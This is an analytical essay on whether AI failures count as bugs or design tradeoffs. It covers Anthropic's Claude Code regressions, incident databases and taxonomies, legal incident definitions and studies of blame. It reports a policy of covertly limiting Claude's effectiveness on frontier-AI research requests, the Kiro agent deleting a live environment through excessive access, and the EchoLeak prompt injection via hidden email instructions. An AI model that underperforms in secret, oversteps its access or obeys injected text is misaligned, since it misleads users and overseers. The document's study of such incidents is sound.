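The bug appeared on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, a deliberate tradeoff to make resuming faster and cheaper. By mistake, it kept discarding the reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued to edit files without any record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

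Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic had intended to shorten the answers but not to worsen the code, much as OpenAI had chosen a reward signal without wanting the flattery that followed.

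Anthropic described each of these changes frankly, but it also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is true of the model files, which had not changed, but less convincing about the product, because Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in exchange for speed.

Users had been pressing Anthropic for weeks. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reported that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported Anthropic's denial that it had lowered the default because it was short of computing power. Axios also printed an analyst's exchange in which Claude assessed the accusations, but Claude's assessment is no better as evidence than Grok's apology. Fortune (2026) reported that when the postmortem appeared, some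 users felt the company had "gaslit" them and doubted that it had found everything.

Less than two months later, Anthropic had to defend a limit that was both deliberate and hidden. Under a policy in the system card, the document Anthropic published about its new models, the models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic again apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

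Reports differ on whether the hidden limits had taken effect. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes them as planned, although its headline refers to "invisibly throttling" researchers. The policy targeted particular kinds of request and wasn't about server costs, so it doesn't show that Anthropic lied about the bugs of 2025. But it makes "never intentionally degrade" hard to accept as a general promise, and it shows that a company can lower the quality of answers in ways users may be unable to detect.

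### Blameless postmortems

Anthropic's reports name faulty code, missing tests and bad defaults, but not the employees responsible. This follows a common practice in software operations, the blameless postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes and the follow-up work. A blameless postmortem must be written without accusing "any individual or team" of bad behaviour, and on the assumption that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had.

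Google traces blameless postmortems to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. The rationale is that engineers who fear punishment will hide their mistakes, and the organisation will then repeat them. If an engineer deletes a database, asking why one command could do so much damage is more useful than firing the engineer and leaving the command unchanged. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* advises asking how a mistake happened instead of who made it, but says people find this difficult after a failure.

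Google describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately and later described the incident at a company meeting. Colleagues awarded him two bonuses, and thousands of employees applauded. In a later chapter with the same title, Google claims that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. It bases this on its own experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar companies that do assign blame. The claim is still plausible, because a fault can't be fixed if the people who know about it don't report it.

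Blameless reporting works less well when managers made the important decision. An engineer who typed a wrong command usually did not expect damage, but a manager who cut staff or testing to meet a deadline may have understood the risk well. That is awkward to write down under a rule that presumes everyone "did the right thing". A blameless report on Uber's crash could record that the car had no second employee without explaining why Uber had made that change.

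A blameless report can still state what managers decided, what they knew and what they hoped to gain. Google's reviewers ask whether a report goes deep enough into the root cause. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* similarly argues that people should discuss engineers' mistakes openly and then look for the reasons behind them. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it explained why it had lowered the default effort and what its tests had shown, but it did not say who had approved the change.

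Google developed its practice mainly for colleagues, who can question a draft and look at the logs. The public sees only what a company releases, which is sometimes nothing, as with Amazon's internal review of the Kiro outage. A promise not to blame individuals may help engineers speak honestly inside a company, but it gives outsiders no reason to think the published version is complete.

### When "bug" is a fair label

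"Bug" is a fair label when the maker can identify what the system should have done, independently of the complaint, and can restore that behaviour by correcting a specific fault. The maker must also not have chosen the failure or knowingly accepted it as a tradeoff. The three faults of 2025 meet these conditions, as far as outsiders can tell. So does the repeated loss of reasoning in Claude Code, but the lower default effort does not, because it worked as Anthropic intended.

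The answers to the four questions largely support calling the 2025 failures bugs. Anthropic had specified that users should get equivalent answers from every kind of server, and Claude's software did not meet that specification. No public evidence shows that anyone had accepted the degraded answers beforehand. The company had accepted some risk by using an approximate method and limited monitoring, but many engineering teams do that, and the method was only supposed to affect very unlikely tokens.

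Anthropic could have reduced the risk by using exact selection from the start, which would have been slower, and by testing its live servers continuously. It could also have used fewer kinds of chip. Philipp Schmid, who works at Google DeepMind, a rival, asked whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms was worth the effort and the impact on customers. Using fewer platforms would have left less to go wrong, but it would also have given Anthropic fewer chips when it was already short of capacity.

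Besides fixing the faulty code, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on live servers and better tools for investigating complaints. Six months later, its internal tests again failed to reproduce the problems users reported, and users again helped to find the causes. But the 2026 problems were in Claude Code, not in the servers that run the models, so the new checks may have worked where Anthropic had installed them.

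## What incident databases and taxonomies record about cause

Claude's degraded answers came from faulty code, while ChatGPT's flattery came from decisions about training. Someone classifying both under one common scheme for AI incidents could still record the same intent (unintentional) and timing (after deployment). This matters because researchers use incident records to learn which failures recur, and several new laws require companies to report incidents. Most of these records describe the harm in far more detail than the cause.

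### How the main collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports about the same event, mostly news articles, into a single incident. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Its basic fields cover what happened, when, who allegedly deployed the system and who came to harm, but not why it happened. Editors can add codes from several taxonomies (fixed sets of categories), but the same paper found that they do so inconsistently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no taxonomy covers the whole database.

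One of AIID's taxonomies, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. Annotators don't have to explain why the system behaved as it did.

Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), comes closer to recording cause. Annotators record a system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technique it used and the technical failure that led to the harm. They mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it, which suits short or incomplete news reports. But the failures GMF covers are technical, such as too little training data or "concept drift", where the world changes after a model is trained.

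*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Coders classifying the incident attributed the remarks to "distributional bias". With inside information, an investigator could have checked whether the company's instructions to its human raters, which the company could change, had skewed the training.

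The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its causal fields are entity (whether a human or an AI system was the main cause), intent and timing, and it also sorts risks into seven domains. AIID also displays MIT codes, some assigned by machine. AIID defines the entity as whichever one "is presented as the main cause", so coders record the main cause given in the reports, which may not be what an investigation would find.

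The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles. Software classifies each event as an incident or a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and writes a short justification. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, so it can include systems that people object to even when nothing broke. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC held 2,249 records in June 2026 and AIID held 1,505.

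The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents and other autonomous systems. Each of its 487 records has a source and a supporting quotation. The coders recorded whether the agent itself acted (380 records), was the target of an attack or exposure (69), or produced output that a person then acted on (36). The other two records came from tests that only drew out a response.

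Another field in the registry shows how the event came to light, and 92 records are "safety failures" that no attacker triggered. This separates accidents from attacks, but the registry's main fields do not show whether an accident was a bug, a bad default or a risk that someone accepted.

### Whether a system that worked as designed can cause an incident

Uber's test car delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to. Whether such a case counts as an incident depends on the definition of "incident".

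| Definition | Wording that bears on cause | Harm from a system that worked as designed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | "development, use or malfunction" | Included, usually as "use" |
| AIID | An AI system "is implicated" | Included |
| AIAAIC | A "sudden" event that becomes public | Included if sudden, otherwise possibly as a controversy |
| EU AI Act | "an incident or malfunctioning" | Probably included, but the Act does not define "incident" |
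| California's SB 53 | Four listed events, such as loss of control of a frontier model | Included only if one of the four occurs |

The OECD's wording covers almost any harm but does little to separate causes. "Use" can mean either what a customer did with a product or the company's decision to put it into service, so an entry coded as "use" does not show whose conduct to examine.

The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, such as death or serious damage to property. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of the laws they compared defines the general term "incident". It is sensible to read the word as covering more than malfunctions, since otherwise the Act would not need both terms. A company's lawyers could still argue that no incident occurred if the system met its specification.

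A provider must report a serious incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within ten days if someone dies and within 15 days otherwise. In its draft reporting template, the European Commission asks "What went wrong with the system?" A provider whose product followed its design could truthfully answer "nothing", even if the design was dangerous. The template also has a question about the likely cause, where the provider could mention the design.

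California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, whether or not anything malfunctioned. Three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. New York has adopted the same definition. The Uber, Tesla, Cruise, Kiro, ChatGPT and Grok cases would probably all fall outside it.

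American rules for medical devices address design more directly. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. The federal regulation lists malfunction, "improper or inadequate design", labelling and user error as separate ways a device can contribute. A manufacturer must therefore report such a death even if the device met its specification.

### Three cases under three schemes

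The Kiro outage, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images show how much the cause recorded for an incident depends on the classification scheme. The three schemes below are the OECD's three words, MIT's causal fields and a proposal by Ezell and colleagues. The proposal divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and one incident can involve all three. System factors include training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information an agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent has a mind.

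In the table, codes marked "published" come from existing entries or papers, while those marked "suggested" are based only on the schemes' definitions.

| Case | OECD | MIT tracker's fields | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | Published: malfunction | Published: AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Suggested: contextual (excessive access), perhaps also cognitive (a bad decision) |
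| GPT-4o's flattery | Suggested: development, perhaps only as a hazard | Suggested: human, unintentional, post-deployment | Published: system |
| Grok's images | Published: malfunction, use, misuse and, once, "design and deployment choices" | Suggested: human and intentional if users are the main cause, AI and unintentional if the filter is; post-deployment | Suggested: system (loose instructions and filters) and contextual (users' requests) |

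The OECD monitor's software labelled the incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, a "malfunction" in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry that also notes that Amazon blamed user error. No public evidence shows that Kiro malfunctioned. According to Amazon, the access controls failed, and these are conventional software. "Use" would have been a safer code because it would have been accurate whichever part had failed.

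The entry also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the *Financial Times* had reported that engineers let Kiro make them. It classifies the outage as a disruption of critical infrastructure, on the grounds that many businesses depend on cloud computing. That classification is too broad, because the outage affected a tool that shows customers their bills.

The AI Incident Database's editors described the outage more carefully, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" and listing Amazon's rebuttal as a response. The machine-assigned codes can't express such doubt. They list AI as the main cause and put the outage under "lack of capability or robustness", though a capable agent can still have too much access. The database entry even lists Kiro and Cost Explorer among the parties that allegedly "developed and deployed" the system.

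Wang and colleagues coded the same outage as "overextension of delegated authority", a category for permissions granted for one purpose that then extend to others. This is the most useful of the published codes because it identifies what AWS could change. In their account, the agent inherited the engineer's permissions and place in the approval process, so a control meant to involve a second person no longer did. However, they state as fact that Kiro bypassed the second approval, which the evidence does not establish. They cite an AIAAIC entry and omit Amazon's denial.

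The closest entry in the OECD's monitor to GPT-4o's April update is *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), which covers the later lawsuits and attributes the harm to the system's "use". "Development" fits the update better, because OpenAI traced the flattery to the model's training. If nobody was harmed in the few days it was live, the update was a hazard and not an incident under the OECD's definitions.

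What a coder enters in the entity field of MIT's taxonomy depends on which account of OpenAI's update they read. OpenAI described its own decisions, which suggests "human", while a news story about a chatbot that had started flattering users suggests "AI".

The monitor's software-generated summary for OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) gives the cause as "lapses in its safeguards". That phrase came from the chatbot itself, but its place in an international database makes it look official. Some of the software's notes on individual articles credit the company with acknowledging the lapses.

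The labels in those notes are also inconsistent. Of 30 notes from 2 January 2026, 15 contain "malfunction" or "malfunctioned", six contain "misuse" and one contains "design and deployment choices". Yahoo and Business Insider ran a story under the same headline, but the software's note on only one copy mentions misuse. Its note on a Boing Boing article headlined "How Musk's decisions led to Grok making abusive deepfakes of kids" refers to "use and malfunction" but not to the decisions.

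By July the label had shifted towards the user. OECD's *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026) describes Grok as "being misused", though its summary also mentions failures in the safeguards. "Misused" is fair, since the man is accused of deliberately making such material. But the change also follows the news coverage, which was about the company's safeguards in January and its lawsuit against the user in July.

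The prose description of *Incident 1329* in the AI Incident Database explains Grok's images better than a single label would, because it separates what each party did. Users reportedly prompted Grok to alter the photos, and Grok reportedly generated and publicly distributed the results.

### What "unintentional" hides

MIT's intent field classifies a case as "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal", which differs from the everyday meaning of "intentional". A lawnmower maker that knows its mowers will seriously injure about 20 people expects those injuries but doesn't intend them. Someone coding the case would almost certainly enter "unintentional", so the record would look the same as one for a fault that nobody had imagined.

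"Unintentional" is also accurate for the real failures at AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, but in the first two there are public signs that someone had weighed the risk and gone ahead. AWS did not want to lose Cost Explorer, but it had let AI tools use their operators' permissions. OpenAI wrote that the update's flattery had effects "that were not intended", but it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts. There is no such public sign for Anthropic's compiler fault.

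Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. An incident database could similarly record whether anyone knew about a risk before the incident. It should probably avoid the legal terms, since an editor with only a few news articles cannot fairly call a company reckless.

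The timing field reveals little about cause because it records when the risk occurs, and nearly every incident in a database of real-world harm occurs after deployment. OpenAI chose its reward signal before it released the April update, but the flattery reached users afterwards, so "post-deployment" is the natural code. Adding the date of the decision that made the harm possible would reveal more about the cause.

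### Gaps in the records

AIID and the OECD's monitor depend heavily on news coverage. They seldom contain an agent's instructions, its logs or a company's internal documents, and they omit failures that a company noticed and fixed quietly. Wang and colleagues warn that such collections may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Public databases also differ in which incidents they include. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in AIID, but only six appeared in both.

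The mixture of sources also distorts any statistic about outcomes. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 87 of their 92 safety failures but in only two of 199 cases that security researchers had reported responsibly. The overall share of harmful incidents therefore depends mostly on how many researchers' reports a collection includes. Among the records where a generative system itself acted, 24 per cent involved actual harm, but the figure rose to 40 per cent when Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records.

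Counting rules also tend to understate the role of design choices. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record, however many people it affects. Thousands of Grok images can likewise become one incident, while two crashes of the same car model usually become two. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A single default that harms many people in the same way may therefore count for less than a few unrelated accidents.

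Human coders also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A field can look reliable simply because almost every record has the same value. If two coders each label 95 per cent of incidents "post-deployment", they would agree on 90.5 per cent of incidents by chance. Agreement on 95 per cent would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.47.

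Careful work can produce much higher agreement between coders. Wang and colleagues went through more than 16 rounds of revision before two of them independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure and reached 0.95 for whether the agent had low or high autonomy. They deliberately used only evidence in the source reports and avoided inferring anyone's intentions, so their results do not show that coders could agree on whether a company had accepted a risk.

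Kumar and colleagues do not report a kappa, because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels. They marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on who or what had acted. Of the records where the agent acted, 33 per cent involved actual harm, but that figure could range from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how the debatable cases are resolved. That range is wide for a fairly basic question about cause, but flagging the debatable records is a good idea because a single code would hide the disagreement.

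AIID's editors accept several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that different taxonomies answer different questions. They are right that a record can usefully include codes for both harm and cause. But none of the common taxonomies has a code for a known risk that somebody accepted, so using more of them still leaves no way to code that cause.

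### Schemes that make room for design

Raji and colleagues offer a more direct treatment of design in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that people often debate whether an AI product is ethical while assuming that it works, when many products don't. Their taxonomy has four groups of failure:

- impossible tasks, which no system could do because of the nature of the task or the available data;
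- engineering failures, which include bad design, faulty implementation and missing safety features;
- failures after deployment, such as attacks or interactions that nobody anticipated;
- communication failures, in which a company overstates or misrepresents what a product can do.

This would separate several cases that MIT's fields group together. Anthropic's compiler fault was an implementation failure, while the training behind GPT-4o's flattery was closer to a design failure. Uber's decision to switch off the car's factory-installed automatic braking would count as a missing safety feature. A jury heard the argument that the name "Autopilot" was a communication failure.

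The taxonomy is less suited to products that do what their makers want. Spicy Mode worked as designed when it made sexual images of adults who did not exist, as did the National Football League's formula when it paid Black players less. Critics object to the aim in such cases, so "functionality failure" is the wrong description. A company could also call almost any surprise an unanticipated interaction, much as Cruise's chief executive used "edge case", unless whoever classifies the incident has to check whether anyone had anticipated it.

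Medical-device engineers have a better term for the user's part in a failure, "use error." The international standard IEC 62366-1 defines it as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Suppose a nurse means to set an infusion pump to 1.0 but enters 10 because the decimal point is hard to see. The nurse's action caused the overdose, but calling it a use error leaves open whether to retrain the nurse or redesign the display.

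The standard treats "abnormal use" separately, defining it as a deliberate departure from normal use whose risk the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the user interface. The second condition makes alternative design part of the definition of misuse, because a manufacturer has to consider whether it could reasonably have done more before calling something abnormal use.

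The distinction would be useful for AI products, though the standard applies only to those that are medical devices. George McGee, the Tesla driver who bent down for his phone, expected the car to cope, so his inattention looks more like a use error than abnormal use. Some people who used Grok to make abusive images intended the harm. But xAI could have refused requests made in plain words, so those would not meet the second condition. Defeating a well-designed filter after many attempts probably would meet it.

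The comparison is limited because the medical standard concerns the interface, while many AI failures start in training. The manufacturer also usually makes the first classification, and it has an interest in the result.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. On this view, an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

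The analyst first identifies the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it. They then map everyone and everything that should have enforced the rule, from software and operators to managers and regulators, along with the instructions and feedback that passed between them. They establish what each one did and, where people were involved, why that seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for weaknesses that affected the whole system, such as poor communication or commercial pressure, and recommends changes.

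In the Kiro case, the hazard would be the loss of a live service, and the rule might be that no person or agent can delete one without an independent check. Five things could have enforced that rule: Kiro's requests for approval, the engineer, the permission system, AWS's review policy and the managers who oversaw it. An analyst would ask why the policy did not require a second approval for this change, and whether managers believed an agent was no riskier than the engineer running it. "User error" covers at most two of the five, the engineer and whoever set the permissions.

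CAST is the most thorough of these methods, but it is slow and needs the company's cooperation. It also produces an explanation instead of a category code, so researchers cannot easily count the results across a thousand incidents. And an analyst can always find another manager or regulator who might have done more, so it is hard to decide where to stop.

### Which documents would show the cause

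An investigator can apply any of these schemes only with the right evidence. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds that investigators of agent incidents need:

| Evidence | Examples | What it would help to show about Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User's request, model's written reasoning, commands | What the engineer asked for and whether Kiro requested approval |
| System documentation and access | Standing instructions, training methods, change logs | Whether a recent update had changed Kiro's behaviour |
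| Tool information | Permissions, credentials, errors | How Kiro gained the power to delete the environment |

Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold most of this information. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the less sensitive parts and companies to keep the rest for investigators, though they acknowledge the privacy drawbacks. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. An investigator who requests logs two months after an incident may therefore find none.

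A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of cause, because it does not always match the process that produced the model's actions. An agent might write that it deleted an environment to fix a fault when something else in its instructions actually influenced it.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show the value of evidence about a system's inner workings. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described what could happen but not how Microsoft's filters worked or why the model followed the instructions, so outsiders could not tell whether the fix had addressed the cause.

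Their list covers what an agent did better than what its makers had decided. A change log can show that OpenAI added a reward signal on a certain date, but not what its staff expected or which warnings they had heard. Sidhu and colleagues come closer to filling this gap by recommending that companies preserve records of approvals, safeguards, the risks they have accepted and design changes made after release.

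However, Sidhu and colleagues' own reporting template is less specific. Reporters can tick "organisational context" or "governance or policy gaps" as suspected causes and describe known limitations in a separate box, but they have no option for a risk that the company knew about and accepted. The OECD's proposed reporting form has categories for people's conduct (overreliance, intentional misuse and human error), though reporters can also describe failures in the data, model or system.

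### A field for design tradeoffs

Wang and colleagues propose several additions to AIAAIC and AIID. They would record how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. These facts describe the arrangement in which the system ran, and a company chooses most of that arrangement in advance. They still don't show what the company knew when it chose. A field for design tradeoffs would turn the questions about accepted risk and safer alternatives into entries that an editor can fill in:

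1. Which decision, default or omission made the harm possible or more likely?
2. What did the people who approved it know about the risk, and which document from before the incident shows this?
3. What did they expect to gain, such as speed, lower costs, fewer false alarms or more privacy?
4. Which alternative was available, and what would it have made worse?

Each answer should cite a source and be marked as documented, alleged, disputed or unknown. Requiring an earlier document guards against hindsight, and the last question lets companies explain why the option that looked safer was worse.

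Database editors could rarely complete such a field from news reports alone. They could fill in much of it from OpenAI's second account of the April update. For Kiro, the answers to the second question are probably in AWS's unreleased postmortem. For Grok, they may emerge if Virginia and Oregon obtain internal documents in their lawsuits.

The company that made a system usually knows the most about why it failed but has the least reason to write it down. If a database field for design tradeoffs could become evidence in court, companies might stop recording their doubts about a design, which would leave investigators with less information. American aviation and road safety offer a partial model. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, so the board's investigators can examine decisions without settling who pays. Victims can still use much of the underlying factual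 evidence in court.

An independent investigator with access to internal documents would be best placed to fill in the field. The EU AI Act relies first on the provider, which must investigate serious incidents in its own high-risk system and report them to the authorities. A regulator could add the four questions to the provider's final report and check a sample of the answers against internal documents. Public databases could adopt the same field now, enter "unknown" for most incidents, and update the entries as court filings and official reports appear.

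## Studies of whether wording changes who is blamed

The AI Incident Database records little about why systems fail, but the news reports it collects often quote the companies involved. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used the database to study what companies and others say after an incident. Other researchers have tested experimentally how accounts of a failure affect readers, though mostly with car crashes and invented companies.

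### How companies respond

In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. By the database's definition, a response is a public, official statement from someone who allegedly built or ran the system. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 qualified. (One passage of their paper gives a total of 64, but 163 fits their other figures, including a finding that 97 per cent of the tagged responses fell short of the definition.)

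Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Others were companies' replies to journalists or regulators, which often blamed a third party or the user. When a tool for predicting sepsis made significantly more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it to their practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

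The official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch. Richards and colleagues found that these statements promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned. OpenAI's second account of ChatGPT's flattery and Anthropic's reports on Claude were far more informative.

One company had both built and run the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Nobody knew who had built or run it in 9.4 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with a tagged response, usually because the incident involved a deepfake. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable company to blame does not make a response more likely. This conclusion is weakly supported, because the tag covers both company statements and other people's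 reactions, and the anonymous maker of a deepfake will not issue a statement. The editors also began tagging only in 2023, so a missing tag doesn't mean that a company stayed silent. The evidence that companies shift blame is firmer because it comes from their own words, but the paper gives no count of how often they did it.

### Wording and facts in crash reports

Road-safety researchers have the most direct evidence on wording. A Rutgers and Texas A&M group reviewed 200 news articles about crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists and found that journalists repeatedly wrote "a pedestrian was hit". The phrase leaves out the driver and makes the pedestrian the subject of the sentence, and linguistic studies suggest that readers blame the subject more.

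In 2019 the group, led by the urban planner Tara Goddard, asked people to read different versions of one crash story. Some of the changes were tiny, such as adding only the words "by a car" (Rutgers Bloustein School, *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, 2020). Readers were much less likely to blame the pedestrian when the story used the word "crash" and made the driver the subject, according to Hannigan (2021) in *Research*.

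In *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany in 2025 with 1,537 adults, a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Each person read one of three reports about a driver who killed a pedestrian, then assigned shares of responsibility that added up to 100 per cent.

| Version of the report | Driver's share | Pedestrian's share | Other factors | Readers who would revoke the driver's licence |
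|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording ("accident", "pedestrian hit by car") | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% | 29.8% |
| Driver as subject ("collision", "driver hits pedestrian") | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% | 35.8% |
| Driver as subject, plus facts about the road | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% | 49.0% |

The new wording moved about 4.5 percentage points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver. This changed which of them received the larger share, but it was small compared with the differences between individual readers (about a fifth of a standard deviation). Adding facts had a larger effect. The pedestrian's share fell by another 11 points in the last version, which reported that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year. That version also left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the man.

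The last version is therefore hardly a test of wording, because learning that drivers speed on a road without a crossing is a good reason to blame the pedestrian less. The middle version changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola also cite older research suggesting that the English word "accident" alone may do little to make a crash seem unpreventable. If other single words have as little effect, replacing "glitch" with "design flaw" in an otherwise identical story may not change much either.

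Opinions about remedies changed less than blame did. Support for redesigning the street rose from 66.9 per cent with the usual wording to 72.6 per cent with the added facts. This rise was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports more support for structural measures. Support for police checks rose significantly, from 65.4 to 70.9 per cent, and fewer people wanted a campaign to teach pedestrians how to cross safely.

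Richards and colleagues noticed that context also mattered in coverage of Tesla. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, a journalist pointed out that this was the third such report involving an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla could offer a system it admitted was unfinished. Readers who know about two similar crashes will find it harder to attribute this one to a careless driver.

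The advice to name the person who acted is harder to follow with AI. Hannigan objects to "a car hit a person" because nobody would write that a hammer hit someone, but makes an exception for when self-driving cars are available. In the Tempe crash, "Driver hits pedestrian" would have misled readers because Rafaela Vasquez was not steering, while "Uber test car hits pedestrian" would have drawn attention to the company. A headline writer has to choose a subject before investigators have established what happened.

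### Blame shared between a person and a machine

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of research published in 2020, tested how people divide blame when a car has two drivers. One drove and the other was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. In the main scenario, both failed to swerve and the car killed a pedestrian. In the first experiment, 786 American participants rated the two drivers separately, scoring each from 0 to 100 for blame and for causal responsibility. The figures below combine the two scores.

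| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Person | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Person | Person | 73.5 | 74.0 |

The machine's rating for the same mistake was 10 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a person than when both drivers were machines. In a second experiment, with 779 people, a fully autonomous car scored 75.6, but the same failure scored 59.5 when a person was supervising. Participants blamed a machine and a person almost equally when only one driver made a mistake, so they were not simply favouring machines. The difference also disappeared in a third experiment, with 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

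In both the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash near Williston, a machine was driving and a person was supervising. Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers in such cases, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to correct this. The Benavides verdict only partly fits their prediction, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver but also imposed punitive damages on Tesla. The jurors had heard both sides argue over the evidence, whereas the people in the experiment read a short description in which both drivers had plainly erred.

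*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five more recent experiments on AI agents, each with between 50 and about 160 people from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI's blame at 73.7 out of 100 and the user's at 49.7. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal of getting money made almost no difference.

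If people judge real incidents in the same way, blame would depend heavily on what the engineer asked Kiro to do. People would blame the agent more if the request was to fix a fault, and the engineer more if it was to delete the environment.

Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story included a developer that had failed to run safety tests, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. They gave the developer similar blame whether it had skipped the tests or had found the danger and released the system anyway to beat its competitors. A court could treat the second as much worse, but the two stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so the similar ratings do not prove that people ignore this distinction.

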